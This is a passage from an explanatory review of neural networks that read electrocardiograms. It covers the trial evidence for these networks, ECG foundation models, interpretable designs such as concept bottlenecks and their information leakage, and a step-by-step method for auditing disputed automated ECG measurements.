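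Researchers have used the same method with other sources of labels. One team trained a network on 1.5 million ECGs to detect high blood potassium, using laboratory results as labels, and reached an AUROC of 0.853 to 0.883 with only two leads. Atrial fibrillation often comes and goes, so a patient with the condition may have a normal rhythm during a ten-second ECG. Networks can estimate from that normal recording whether the patient is prone to the arrhythmia, perhaps because the atria have already changed subtly. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* compares such uses to radiologists checking a scan for problems other than the one that prompted it.

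A rule that every feature must have a stated meaning would forbid all these networks in their present form. That is the strongest point in favour of learned features, but it holds only if handcrafted features could not match them, and the lack of a criterion for human readers doesn't establish this. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which conventional ECG findings, along with blood tests and medical history, helped identify people with a low ejection fraction. A statistical model that combined hundreds of measurements might detect much of what a network does, but only head-to-head tests can show how much.

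Clinicians can sometimes check a network's output even when they cannot check the features behind it. An echocardiogram shows whether the ejection fraction is low, and a blood test measures the potassium level. A predicted tendency to atrial fibrillation is harder to check, because weeks of normal rhythm on a monitor do not rule it out. If a network predicts that a patient is likely to die within 90 days, no test can show at the time whether the prediction is right.

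Confirmatory tests matter because even an accurate network raises many false alarms when a condition is rare. Suppose that 20 people in 1,000 have an ejection fraction of 35% or less. With the sensitivity and specificity above, the network would flag about 17 of them and about 140 of the other 980, so only 11% of those flagged would have the condition. Some of the people with false alarms may be in the early stages of disease. Attia and colleagues found that patients with a positive result and a normal scan were more likely than others to develop a weak ventricle later. This makes the network more useful but its errors harder to identify, because a doctor can't tell at the time whether a particular false alarm is an early warning.

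### What happened in randomized trials

Three large trials compared patients whose doctors received a network's results with patients who had usual care. The EAGLE trial, described in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021), randomized 120 primary care teams in the United States. Tsai and colleagues randomized individual inpatients treated by non-cardiologists at a hospital in Taiwan. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a trial, also in Taiwan, of warnings that a patient was at high risk of death.

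| Trial | Patients | Outcome | With the network | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAGLE | 22,641 | New diagnosis of ejection fraction of 50% or less, within 90 days | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Tsai and colleagues | 13,631 | New diagnosis of ejection fraction of 50% or less, within 30 days | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| Mortality alert | 15,965 | Death from any cause within 90 days | 3.6% | 4.3% |

Doctors in EAGLE received no measurements they could check. According to *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, a positive result triggered an email suggesting an echocardiogram. The accompanying report contained a brief description of the algorithm and a phone number for questions. Doctors who neither ordered the scan nor gave a reason for declining it received more emails.

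About 6% of the patients had a positive result. Among these, 49.6% had a scan when their doctors saw the result, compared with 38.1% under usual care. New diagnoses rose as well, to 19.5% from 14.5% under usual care. If every diagnosis followed a scan, about 39% of the scans in the first group and 38% in the second showed a low ejection fraction. The extra diagnoses therefore seem to come from scanning more of the flagged patients, and the reminder emails may explain part of the increase.

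In the trial by Tsai and colleagues, by contrast, the alerts led to more diagnoses from fewer scans. Doctors who received the alerts scanned 231 of 629 flagged patients and found a low ejection fraction in 79. Under usual care, doctors scanned 248 of 583 patients whom the network would have flagged and found it in 50. A possible reason is that doctors who saw an alert consulted cardiologists more often (29.3% against 23.5%), but the researchers added that analysis after looking at the data. Deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly between the two arms.

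Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, pooled these two trials with a smaller one among pregnant and recently pregnant women in Nigeria. Using the network raised new diagnoses by 36%, or one extra case for every 204 people screened. They rate the certainty of this evidence as high in the text but low in their grading table. The lower rating is easier to defend, because doctors knew which patients had the network's help. In the Nigerian trial, every woman in the intervention group also had an echocardiogram whatever her ECG looked like, so the extra cases found there can't all be attributed to the network. More diagnoses also don't necessarily mean better health, and Shaulian and colleagues point out that EAGLE did not settle whether patients received better treatment or lived longer.

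The mortality trial addresses that gap. Its 39 doctors received a report and a warning for patients the network rated high-risk. Across all patients, the death rate was 17% lower with the warnings (95% confidence interval 1% to 30%), or roughly one fewer death per 140 patients. Most of the benefit was among patients with high-risk ECGs, whose death rate was 31% lower. In *When Medical AI Is Lifesaving*, the cardiologist Eric Topol puts this at 7 lives saved per 100 such patients and compares it with the most effective treatments in medicine.

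Nobody knows exactly how the warnings saved lives. High-risk patients in the intervention group received more intensive care, but they died of many different causes, and Topol calls the unknown mechanism the trial's main limitation. This is close to an ideal case for London's argument, because doctors could establish the benefit by experiment before anyone could explain it.

Still, the confidence interval nearly includes no effect, and other hospitals need to repeat the result. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, includes no other randomized trial that reports a mortality benefit as its primary outcome. The trial also compared the network with usual care, not with a warning built on checkable measurements, which might have directed doctors to the same patients. The trial therefore supports using this network but does not show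 that the benefit required learned features.

### Networks on the market in 2026

Hospitals can already buy such systems. Hodson (2026) reports in the trade magazine *DAIC* that in June HeartSciences began offering a network from Bunkerhill Health through its ECG software. The FDA has cleared this network to detect an ejection fraction of 40% or less from a routine ECG. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, pays about $136 for each hospital outpatient assessment with software of this kind. FDA clearance usually means the agency found a device substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which is a much weaker standard of evidence than a trial with deaths as the outcome.

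Imperial College London has developed a tool, using 10 million ECGs, that looks for heart failure and valve disease. In *'Superhuman' AI tool could fast-track heart disease diagnosis from a routine ECG*, Wilkinson (2026) reports that the tool was on trial in National Health Service patients in September and that its developers thought doctors could be using it within a couple of years.

The evidence is thinner for most other conditions. Shaulian and colleagues judge detection of a low ejection fraction to be by far the most mature use. For many other uses, researchers have tested networks only on old records, often from patients already referred for a scan. Those patients may differ considerably from the people a screening program would reach.

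### ECG foundation models

The networks in these trials each learned one task from labelled examples. Foundation models start with more general training, and many of the training methods need no diagnostic labels. Developers may hide stretches of each ECG and train the network to fill them in, or train it to match each ECG with its written report. They then use labelled examples of a particular task either to fit only a new output layer or to continue training the whole network (fine-tuning).

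Al-Masud, Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff (2025), in *Benchmarking ECG FMs*, compared eight ECG foundation models on 26 tasks from 12 public datasets. One of them, ECGFounder, has 33.8 million weights and learned from 10.7 million ECGs with diagnostic labels. Their baseline was a much smaller network, with 2.2 million weights, trained from scratch on the same tasks. After fine-tuning, three foundation models consistently beat the baseline at reading adult ECGs. None was significantly better than the baseline at predicting acute-care outcomes, such as death or admission to intensive care.

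The models' design mattered more than their size. The team's own model, with only 3.8 million weights, ranked first in five of the seven groups of tasks. The clearest advantage of foundation models was that they needed fewer labels. In the range of 250 to 1,000 labelled examples, one matched the baseline with 11% to 42% as many labels, which could make it practical to build classifiers for rare diseases.

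Reported accuracy can be very high. *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation* (2026) describes two models trained on over a million ECGs to recognize 77 conditions. Both had an AUROC of 0.98 on recordings from outside hospitals and public collections. This figure pools the scores for all 77 conditions before ranking them, so scoring common conditions higher than rare ones is enough to raise it. The better model's results were lower on single, harder tasks: 0.926 for detecting a low ejection fraction, 0.767 for detecting an inherited disorder that prolongs the QT interval, and 0.742 for predicting whether a patient would develop atrial fibrillation within five years.

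The choice of model makes a large difference. *Looking Beyond Accuracy* (2026) kept several foundation models fixed, fitted simple classifiers to their features, and scored the results by F1, which combines precision and sensitivity into one number between 0 and 1. For conduction disorders in small samples from a dataset collected in the US state of Georgia, ECGFounder reached 0.83 and the largest version of HuBERT-ECG reached 0.63. The samples contained equal numbers of patients with and without the disorder, so precision would be lower in an ordinary clinic.

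Both benchmarks also give some support to the other side. Al-Masud and colleagues found that models with similar accuracy organized their features very differently, and they question whether accuracy is a sufficient test. Cardiologists therefore can't name the features of one network and expect to find the same ones in the next. *Looking Beyond Accuracy* argues that performance alone can't show whether a model relies on shortcuts.

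### Whether this patient's result is wrong

The main objection to judging by results is that a trial measures an average over its patients, while a doctor has to decide about one person. In the trial by Tsai and colleagues, about two out of three flagged patients who had a scan did not have a low ejection fraction, and their doctors could not tell which ones from the network's score. Scores can also be unstable, as they were on the commercial machine that sorts people by their risk of atrial fibrillation.

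Defenders first point to external validation, testing a network on patients from other hospitals, countries and periods. This can show where a network is weak as well as how well it performs on average. Shaulian and colleagues describe a European study in which a network for low ejection fraction did well overall but worse in patients with a fast heart rate, atrial fibrillation or a wide QRS complex. London proposes that regulators limit each system to the tasks for which it has been validated, much as a drug has approved uses, and that developers identify the conditions under which it fails. A hospital could then withhold the network's result whenever the QRS complex exceeded a set width. Doctors could use that measurement, which they can check, to decide when to distrust the network, although it wouldn't explain the network's output. This protects only against weaknesses that someone has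 looked for in a large enough group of patients.

Calibration is the second part of the reply. In a calibrated classifier, about 20 in 100 of the patients given a 20% risk have the condition. Doctors can weigh that risk against the cost and discomfort of further tests, as they do with many other imperfect tests. But a network can be well calibrated over thousands of patients and still give one of them a score of 90% because of a loose electrode.

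The last part is monitoring after release, with regular audits of accuracy as patients and equipment change. Shaulian and colleagues report that one network for low ejection fraction has remained stable over time and across demographic groups. But audits need the true diagnosis, and hospitals learn it mainly for patients the network flags, because those patients get a scan. At the threshold Tsai and colleagues used, the network had missed more than a quarter of low ejection fractions in earlier testing. A missed patient gets no alert and may not get an echocardiogram, so the error can stay hidden for years. A hospital could estimate how often this happens by scanning a random sample of unflagged patients, at some expense.

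These safeguards work best when a doctor decides what to do and a second test can correct the network. Blackman, reviewing the debate over explainability, similarly finds the case against black boxes that act autonomously compelling, but does not extend it to all medical AI that lacks explanations. Warnings about the risk of death are an intermediate case. Sau, Pastika and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram for mortality and cardiovascular risk estimation*, criticize existing ECG predictions because they give a doctor nothing to act on for the individual patient. The Taiwanese trial suggests that doctors can act on such a warning and save lives. But a doctor who examines the patient and finds nothing wrong still has to choose between giving intensive care that may be unnecessary and ignoring a warning that may be right.

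## The case for learned models that work through readable quantities

A third group of researchers would let a neural network learn from raw ECGs but build it so that every diagnosis passes through quantities a clinician can read. They accept that experts' formulas may miss useful information in the signal, and they distrust explanations added after training. If the readable quantities are steps in the calculation, nobody has to guess whether the network used them. They also hope to lose little or no accuracy. If they are right, Rudin's proposed ban on black boxes would cover many ECG networks, because an equally accurate interpretable model would exist.

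Depending on the design, a clinician may read a duration in milliseconds, a yes-or-no finding, a drawing of a beat or a colored map of the trace.

### Networks that output measurements

The most direct design is to train a network to extract the features. In *ECGXtract*, Abuzied, Abd-Eltawab and colleagues (2025) built convolutional networks that take an ECG and output a standard measurement, such as the QRS duration. They used PTB-XL recordings, with the University of Glasgow program's measurements of those recordings as reference values. In the main experiments, they trained a separate network for each feature.

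The networks' outputs had a mean correlation of about 0.80 with the Glasgow values for 16 global features, which describe the beat as a whole, and 0.82 for features of individual leads. With only lead II as input, the correlation was 0.885 for heart rate, 0.786 for the QT interval, 0.756 for the QRS duration and 0.742 for the PR interval. Using all twelve leads did not improve the results.

Correlation is a lenient test of a measurement, because a network that overestimated every QRS duration by exactly 20 ms would still have a correlation of 1. A correlation of 0.756 means that the network's output accounts for only about 57% of the variation in the Glasgow QRS durations (0.756 squared), which is a concern when a diagnosis depends on whether the duration reaches 120 ms. Abuzied and colleagues recommend plotting the disagreements in their original units, but they report only correlations.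 They also filtered out everything above 40 Hz, the setting that Kligfield and colleagues warn against, so the networks had to estimate wave heights from peaks that the filter had already flattened.

ECGXtract agreed with the Glasgow program more closely than the open-source package ECGDeli did on nine of ten features. The exception was the mean RR interval, which conventional software measures very well because R peaks are easy to find. The comparison favors ECGXtract because its networks were trained on Glasgow values and ECGDeli was not. Abuzied and colleagues caution that closer agreement with the Glasgow program doesn't prove a measurement is correct.

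The QRS duration that ECGXtract estimates is a named quantity with a physiological meaning, and a cardiologist can remeasure it with calipers. It is less clear how the network arrives at its estimate. Separate networks estimate the start, end and duration of the QRS complex, and no constraint makes the duration equal the end minus the start. Abuzied and colleagues did not attach a diagnostic classifier, so it is unknown whether one would use these values.

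### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model includes the classifier. One network, g, estimates the values of several named concepts from the ECG x, and a second model, h, derives the diagnosis from those values alone:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = h(ĉ)

The concepts might be "wide QRS complex" and "second upward deflection in V1". Training requires labels for both the concepts and the diagnosis. A doctor who thinks the model has a concept wrong can replace that concept's value and recompute the diagnosis. This resembles the rule for right bundle-branch block, except that a network has learned to recognize the findings.

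Jia, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained a concept bottleneck model on PTB-XL to compare with their own model. It classified ECGs into five broad classes, using 48 more specific codes from the vocabulary of ECG reports as its concepts. Its mean AUROC was 0.909, compared with 0.918 for the best ordinary network. It did considerably worse than ordinary networks on another dataset, CPSC2018, where the concepts were the same labels it predicted and so gave a doctor no additional information.

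Codes of this kind name findings and diagnoses. A cardiologist can agree or disagree with a code, but can check it by repeating a measurement only if it has a numerical definition. A bottleneck made of intervals and amplitudes would come closer to providing verifiable features.

### How information leaks through a concept

A concept's value can carry information that its name doesn't cover. Most concept bottlenecks pass on a probability rather than a yes or no. Suppose g gives "wide QRS complex" a probability of 0.03 for one patient and 0.30 for another. A doctor would read both as "no", but the difference may reflect some other aspect of the trace, and h can learn to use it. The two patients could then receive different diagnoses because of something that none of the concepts describe.

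Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* with images of handwritten digits. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were always false, and a model given the correct concept labels could only guess, with 50% accuracy. A model given the predicted probabilities of the two concepts was right 69% of the time. The probability of "is a 4" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between 4s and other digits, which varies with the digit's overall shape.

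In another experiment, the label was positive if at least two of three independent facts were true, but the bottleneck had concepts for only two of them. A network given the exact values of those two facts had an AUROC of 0.875. The bottleneck reached 0.999, because training both stages together had put information about the missing fact into the two named values. The weights in these experiments were also a misleading guide to how much each named concept mattered.

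*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* gives leakage an exact definition. The 2024 paper measures it as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the label, c is the concepts' yes-or-no values, and ĉ is their probabilities. H is the remaining uncertainty about the label. Leakage is zero if the probabilities add no information about the label beyond the yes-or-no values.

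The obvious remedies for leakage work only in part. In the digit experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues trained g without any information about odd and even, and it still leaked. Adding an unnamed output to absorb the missing concept and forcing the outputs to be uncorrelated also failed to stop leakage. Replacing probabilities with "yes" or "no" removes the fine differences between them, but a set of yes-or-no answers can still encode other information. Even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about the digits than the team expected.

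Leakage is also hard to notice because it doesn't lower accuracy, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out. That paper tests for leakage by predicting the label from the concepts least related to it. If the network's values for those concepts predict the label better than the true values do, they contain leaked information. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes another test, which shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. The shuffled labels contain no information about the images, so a model that still predicts well must be getting its information some other way. In that paper's tests, one existing design leaked strongly and the paper's own design showed no sign of leakage. Developers may therefore be able to prevent leakage, although these experiments used images, not ECGs.

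Some researchers question whether leakage is always bad. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that restricting the classifier to the bottleneck can substantially reduce accuracy. That loss would be a serious problem for conditions without ECG criteria, such as a low ejection fraction. A developer would have to choose between a less accurate model and one that relies partly on information outside its named concepts.

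Measurements make leakage easier to expose. If a bottleneck passes on a QRS duration of 131 ms and a separate program measures 112 ms on the same trace, a developer can substitute the second value and rerun the classifier. Repeating this for many patients would show how much the diagnoses depend on the actual duration. ECGXtract's outputs would need this kind of test before anyone built a classifier on them, because their errors might differ between sick and healthy patients.

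### Logistic regression on features from a network

Other researchers let a network find its own features and then combine them by logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability. They also try to make the features readable, usually by drawing them, because visible weights don't help when the features have no names.

An autoencoder is one way to do this. An encoder compresses a median beat into a few dozen numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the beat from them. Training reduces the difference between the original and rebuilt beats, and a penalty encourages the numbers to vary independently. The autoencoder in *Deep representation learning of electrocardiogram reveals biological insights in cardiac phenotypes* uses 32 numbers and was first trained on 1.14 million ECGs. A researcher can find out what a number represents by changing only that number and looking at how the rebuilt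 beat changes. For example, the QRS complex might widen.

In *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models*, Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy ECG models lose when they are made explainable. They trained an autoencoder on over 3 million ECGs from Boston and Brazil. The autoencoder described each median beat with 80 numbers and rebuilt the beat from them with a typical error of only 0.006 mV. The team then used several models to predict a patient's age, sex and risk of dying within five years.

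| Model | Input | Mean error in age (years) | AUROC for sex | AUROC for death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | Full recording | 7.50 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Convolutional network | Median beat | 7.60 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Convolutional network | Rebuilt median beat | 8.33 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Small neural network | 80 features | 8.38 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Linear or logistic regression | 80 features | 10.04 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

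Across the rows, AUROC for predicting death falls by 0.03 when the network's input leaves out the rhythm and the variation between beats, and by another 0.03 when it also leaves out details that the autoencoder doesn't reconstruct. It falls by a further 0.05 when a weighted sum replaces the neural network. This last drop suggests that the 80 features don't separate the relevant information cleanly, so a model has to combine them in complicated ways to use it.

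Some of the lost accuracy may not be worth having. Patlatzoglou and colleagues point out that an ordinary network can use small details, such as pacemaker spikes or electrical activity from other muscles, and that some of these may be only spuriously related to the outcome. They did not measure how much of the accuracy gap comes from such shortcuts.

They also tried a model that links the features and the outcome in both directions, so it can draw how a typical beat changes with age. The drawings showed longer PR intervals and wider QRS complexes, which agrees with what cardiologists already know. This model was even less accurate, with an AUROC of 0.72 for predicting death.

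A doctor can look at such drawings, but the features behind them have no agreed names. One feature may alter several parts of the beat at once, and a doctor can't measure it with calipers. The regression uses the features, so this design meets the requirement that features be used, but not the requirement that they be independently measurable.

Lancia and Spitoni (2024), in *Constructing Interpretable Prediction Models with 1D DNNs*, extracted shapes from a network instead. They used a public collection of ECGs from 45,152 patients and worked in four steps:

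1. They trained a convolutional network to recognize one condition.
2. They ran its layers in reverse to find the stretches of each ECG that the network preserved best, and treated these as the most important.
3. They grouped those stretches into 32 typical shapes, each one or two seconds long, and scored every ECG by how closely some part of it matched each shape.
4. They transformed the 32 scores mathematically and used the results in a logistic regression.

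Each model's combined score is the product of three measures of accuracy, with a maximum of 1. For atrial fibrillation, the network scored 0.82 and the regression 0.74. The paper describes this gap as 2.8%, but its figures imply about 10%. For heart attacks, the scores were 0.99 and 0.93, though the whole collection contained only 120 cases. For a slow but regular heartbeat, the regression did better, scoring 0.97 against 0.83.

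Some of the shapes make medical sense. The most useful one for atrial fibrillation had no P wave, whose absence is a standard sign of the condition, and the one for a slow heartbeat contained a single beat in two seconds. The shape for heart attacks was harder to interpret, and Lancia and Spitoni suspected that part of it was an artifact. Anyone with a copy of a shape could match it against an ECG again, so the 32 scores are fairly close to verifiable features. However, the transformation in the last step mixes the scores before the regression assigns weights, so Lancia and Spitoni had to calculate correlations to work out which shapes contributed to an important input.

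Researchers can also look for readable features inside an already trained network. *CADENCE* (2026) re-expresses the internal numbers of an ECG foundation model as a sparse dictionary, in which only a few entries are active for any one ECG. Detecting atrial fibrillation from the deepest layer worked as well with the dictionary as with the original numbers (0.974 and 0.973). The researchers also used the dictionary to recover about 40 measurements, including amplitudes and areas, that they had not evaluated during development. Entries get their names from the report statements that accompany them. An entry that is active mainly on ECGs with right bundle-branch block may respond to the wide QRS complex or to something else these patients share, so its name still needs testing.

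### An autoencoder with named parts

Jia and colleagues' model, TRACE, compresses a ten-second ECG into 32 numbers, divided into three parts that they named before training. Sixteen numbers represent perfusion (the blood supply to the heart muscle), eight represent the heart's structure and eight represent conduction. The output layers for heart attacks and for changes in the T wave and ST segment (the section between the QRS complex and the T wave) receive only the perfusion part. The layer for thickened heart muscle receives only the structure part, and the layer for conduction disorders receives only the conduction part. A decoder rebuilds the ECG.

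TRACE was at least as accurate as ordinary networks on two of three datasets. These are the mean AUROCs across diagnoses:

| Model | PTB-XL | Georgia | CPSC2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary network trained from scratch | 0.918 | 0.847 | 0.935 |
| ECGFounder with a new output layer | 0.914 | 0.864 | 0.958 |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.909 | 0.811 | 0.868 |
| TRACE | 0.920 | 0.873 | 0.893 |

None of the nine labels in CPSC2018 describes the heart's structure, so the researchers replaced the part of the model for structure with one for rhythm. They attribute the weaker result to groups of three labels having to share only eight numbers.

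The design guarantees which part each diagnosis depends on. When Jia and colleagues set the perfusion part to zero, the AUROC for heart attacks and for ST and T-wave changes fell to 0.5, while the AUROC for the other diagnoses did not change. This confirms that those diagnoses depend on the perfusion part, but it doesn't show that the part represents blood supply. Three of their other experiments suggest that the parts correspond only weakly to their names.

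First, they divided the 32 numbers into four blocks of eight and retrained the model with the blocks assigned to different diagnoses, so that a block named "structure" might be used for heart attacks. The AUROCs of all the versions were within 0.0034 of one another. Removing both the partition and a penalty that discourages overlap between the blocks lowered AUROC by 0.017 on PTB-XL. Keeping the diagnoses separate therefore seems to help, whatever the blocks are called.

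Second, they checked whether each kind of information stayed in its own part. A simple classifier given only the conduction part still detected ST and T-wave changes with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.95 from the perfusion part.

Third, they redrew the ECG with parts of the model turned off. TRACE rebuilds the signal through one pathway for depolarization and another for repolarization. Turning off the depolarization pathway changed the energy of both the QRS complex and the ST–T region by less than 1%, although it should mainly have affected the QRS complex. Turning off the repolarization pathway raised the energy of both by 7% to 8%.

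TRACE therefore has named groups of features that the model demonstrably uses, but the individual numbers in those groups have no names and nobody can measure them independently. Every heart attack diagnosis TRACE makes comes from the perfusion part, so a doctor who is told this about one diagnosis learns nothing specific to that patient. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that tracing the design differs from explaining an individual patient's result. Tracing could still help a developer decide where to look for a fault that affects one group of diagnoses.

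### A separate linear model for each patient

Thambawita, Isaksen and colleagues (2026), in *ECG-IMN*, present a network that doesn't compute the diagnosis directly. For each ECG, it generates a weight for every sample in every lead, along with a constant b. The score is then a weighted sum of the voltages:

z = Σ W(l,t) · x(l,t) + b

Here x(l,t) is the rescaled voltage in lead *l* at time *t*, and W(l,t) is its weight. A standard function converts the score z to a probability. For a ten-second, 12-lead recording at 500 samples per second, the model has 60,000 weights. Multiplying each weight by its voltage gives that sample's exact contribution to the score. A heat map shows these contributions, usually added up over short windows.

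The researchers tested the design on PTB-XL by separating normal ECGs from one class of abnormality at a time. At 100 samples per second, its AUROC was within 0.01 of an ordinary convolutional network's on all four tasks. For heart attacks, it was 0.963 against the network's 0.970. At 500 samples per second, the gaps were between 0.009 and 0.017. The tasks were easier than ordinary diagnosis because they left out ECGs that were neither normal nor in the class being tested.

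Thambawita and colleagues regard the map as faithful by design because the contributions and the constant add up exactly to the score, a property that post hoc attribution maps often lack. But an exact sum doesn't make the weights a reason for the diagnosis. Suppose an ECG had only two samples, with values of 2 and 1, and the score was 3. Weights of 1 and 1 give contributions of 2 and 1, while weights of 0 and 3 give contributions of 0 and 3. Both sets of contributions add up to 3, but they assign the score to different parts of the trace. Any black box's score can be written as a weighted sum of its inputs if the weights can change with every patient.

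In an ordinary linear model, a weight also predicts what would happen if the input changed. If the weight is 0.5 and the voltage rises by 1, the score rises by 0.5, for every patient. In ECG-IMN, changing one voltage can change all the weights and the constant as well:

∂z/∂x(j) = W(j) + Σ x(i) · ∂W(i)/∂x(j) + ∂b/∂x(j)

Here i and j each stand for one sample in one lead. The map depends only on the weights, while the other two terms describe how the network sets the weights and the constant, so the map could miss a shortcut in that step. If heart attack ECGs in the training data tended to contain mains hum, as in the experiment by Varam and colleagues, the network could learn to detect the hum and then place large weights on the ST segment. The map would then highlight the ST segment, where a cardiologist expects to see signs of a heart attack, even though the network was relying on the hum.

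The map also shows missing waves poorly. Where a P wave should be but isn't, the voltages are close to zero, so their contributions are small whatever the weights are. The constant b may also carry evidence, but it has no location on the trace, so the map can't show it.

The inputs to the weighted sum are voltages, which anyone can check on the recording. One voltage out of 60,000 means little physiologically, though, and an opaque network sets its weight. The weights would come closer to explaining the output if they stayed nearly the same for similar ECGs, which a developer could test by making small changes to a trace. The team's online tool lets users remove a segment and see how the probability changes, which is more informative than the map alone. Thambawita and colleagues left it to future work to measure how well the maps match regions that experts have marked.

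### Expert and learned features side by side

The least restrictive approach gives a classifier both handcrafted and learned features. *ECGomics* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an open platform that sorts ECG features into four groups. The structural group contains the durations and heights of waves. The intensity group describes the signal's frequencies and complexity, and the functional group includes heart rate variability. The comparative group includes features and predictions from neural networks, such as an estimate of the heart's "age".

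One program computes the expert-defined features, and ECGFounder supplies several hundred or more learned ones. The platform joins them into a single list and passes it to XGBoost, an algorithm that combines many small decision trees. Users can download all the features and study them separately.

The evidence for the approach comes from the group's earlier studies, most of them small. In 201 patients who had undergone a procedure for atrial fibrillation, a model using changes in learned features predicted whether the condition would return, with an AUROC of 0.872. In 392 patients whose ECGs looked normal, learned features combined with clinical information detected severe narrowing of the coronary arteries with a sensitivity of 0.848, compared with 0.545 for standard interpretation. Zhang and colleagues also claim that the combined approach is about as accurate as deep learning and much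 easier to interpret, but they support this with a diagram and give no numbers from a direct comparison.

The expert-defined half of the list contains many verifiable features, including the QRS duration, but nothing makes the classifier rely on them more than on the learned ones. Two patients with the same QRS duration and heart rate could receive different diagnoses because of a number from ECGFounder that nobody can interpret. Adding readable features to a network may improve its accuracy, but the network can still base its decisions on the unreadable ones. A developer could retrain the classifier without the learned features to see how much its accuracy depends on them. If accuracy barely fell, there would be little reason to put them back.

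## How a separate feature stage lets one decision be audited

When a classifier receives only a table of measurements, people can investigate a disputed result by checking separately whether the software measured the features correctly and whether the classifier weighed them properly. A doctor who knows nothing about the classifier can check a reported QT interval of 430 ms against the recording, and an engineer can check what the classifier does with that value without looking at the recording.

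The classifier computes a score, h(m), from a table of measurements, m. An auditor who measures the trace again gets a second table, m′, and can compute h(m′) with the same classifier. The difference between h(m) and h(m′) is the effect of the disputed measurements on the score. If h(m′) still looks wrong, the fault is in the classifier or in something the table leaves out.

A network that goes directly from signal to score has no table of measurements to correct. In hybrids such as ECGomics, correcting the measurements leaves the learned features unchecked, so the audit is incomplete.

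Katoh, Yashima and colleagues (2021), in *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram*, collected 1,524 ECGs from Japanese clinics on which the software had printed an inappropriate diagnosis. They treat inaccurate measurement and inadequate diagnostic algorithms as separate types of error. One patient, a 50-year-old woman with dizziness, had a heart rate of 35 beats per minute and complete heart block, in which no impulses pass from the atria to the ventricles. The software reported only first-degree block, the mildest form, and she later needed a pacemaker. Katoh and colleagues suspected faults in both the measurement and diagnostic stages but could not confirm them, because manufacturers keep many details of their programs secret. An outside auditor therefore needs access to the measurements that pass between the stages, not just a two-stage program.

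It is hard to tell from the printed diagnosis alone which stage failed. In atrial fibrillation the atria produce small irregular waves, and Katoh and colleagues think that software sometimes misidentifies the larger ones as P waves and reports first-degree block. The rule for first-degree block may be sound in such a case. Software also seems to draw wrong conclusions from correct measurements. In a Swedish study, *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, 7% of the software's diagnoses of atrial fibrillation were wrong, commonly because extra beats had made the rhythm irregular. The software may have measured those irregular intervals correctly but misclassified the rhythm.

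### The audit step by step

An audit of one decision has five steps:

1. Recover the original recording and the versions of the software that analyzed it.
2. Inspect the fiducial points on the trace.
3. Measure the disputed features again.
4. Recompute the output from the new measurements.
5. Locate the fault.

The auditor needs the signal that the software analyzed, and a stored copy may differ from it. Kligfield and colleagues explain that some systems compress ECGs before storing them, which distorts the fast parts of the signal most. The height of an R wave may therefore change more than the shape of a T wave. The auditor should first run the same software version on the recovered signal. If this doesn't reproduce the original measurements and score, the auditor has the wrong recording, version or settings.

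Fiducial points are easiest to judge as vertical lines drawn on the trace. According to Katoh and colleagues, software misplaces the start of the P wave and the end of the T wave especially often, because both slope gently. Kligfield and colleagues say the T-wave end that the software finds across all leads should match a clear T-wave end in at least one of them. They may not match if the software has included the U wave, a small wave that follows the T wave in some people. *The arrhythmogenic cardiotoxicity of the quinoline and structurally related antimalarial drugs*, a systematic review, mentions a trial of a high-dose malaria treatment that investigators stopped because the QT interval seemed to have lengthened, but the machine had measured to the end of the U wave.

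The auditor should also check which beats the software measured. *Man versus machine?* (Tran, Brunnquell and colleagues, 2019) describes a 26-year-old woman with anorexia and a dangerously low potassium level. The software gave a QTc of 485 ms, but doctors using digital calipers got 657 ms with the same correction formula. She had frequent extra beats, some of which began before the previous T wave had ended. Tran and colleagues think the software cut those QT intervals short and then averaged them with the rest. They also note that the QT interval after an extra beat is unreliable, so the manual figure is uncertain too.

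Remeasuring a feature by hand is a fair test of the software only if both use the same definition. Alqarawi and Allwaim (2024), in *Prevalence and predictors of false positive QTc prolongation by the automated measurement*, compared GE's 12SL program with a physician who used the tangent method. The physician drew a line along the steepest part of the T wave's final slope and took the point where it met the baseline as the end of the wave. The software superimposes all the leads, which often gives a later end. Its QT intervals were 18 ms longer on average, a gap that can arise without a mistake by either the physician or the software.

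Readers also disagree with one another. *Accuracy of popular automatic QT Interval algorithms assessed by a 'Gold Standard'* cites differences of up to 28 ms between experts measuring the QT interval by hand, and says that automatic measurements are more reproducible. An audit of a borderline case therefore needs at least two readers, preferably ones who haven't seen the software's value.

After correcting a feature, the auditor has to update every feature that depends on it before recomputing the output. A new QT interval changes QTc, and moving the start of the QRS complex changes the PR, QRS and QT intervals. If several measurements were wrong, correcting them one at a time helps show which mattered.

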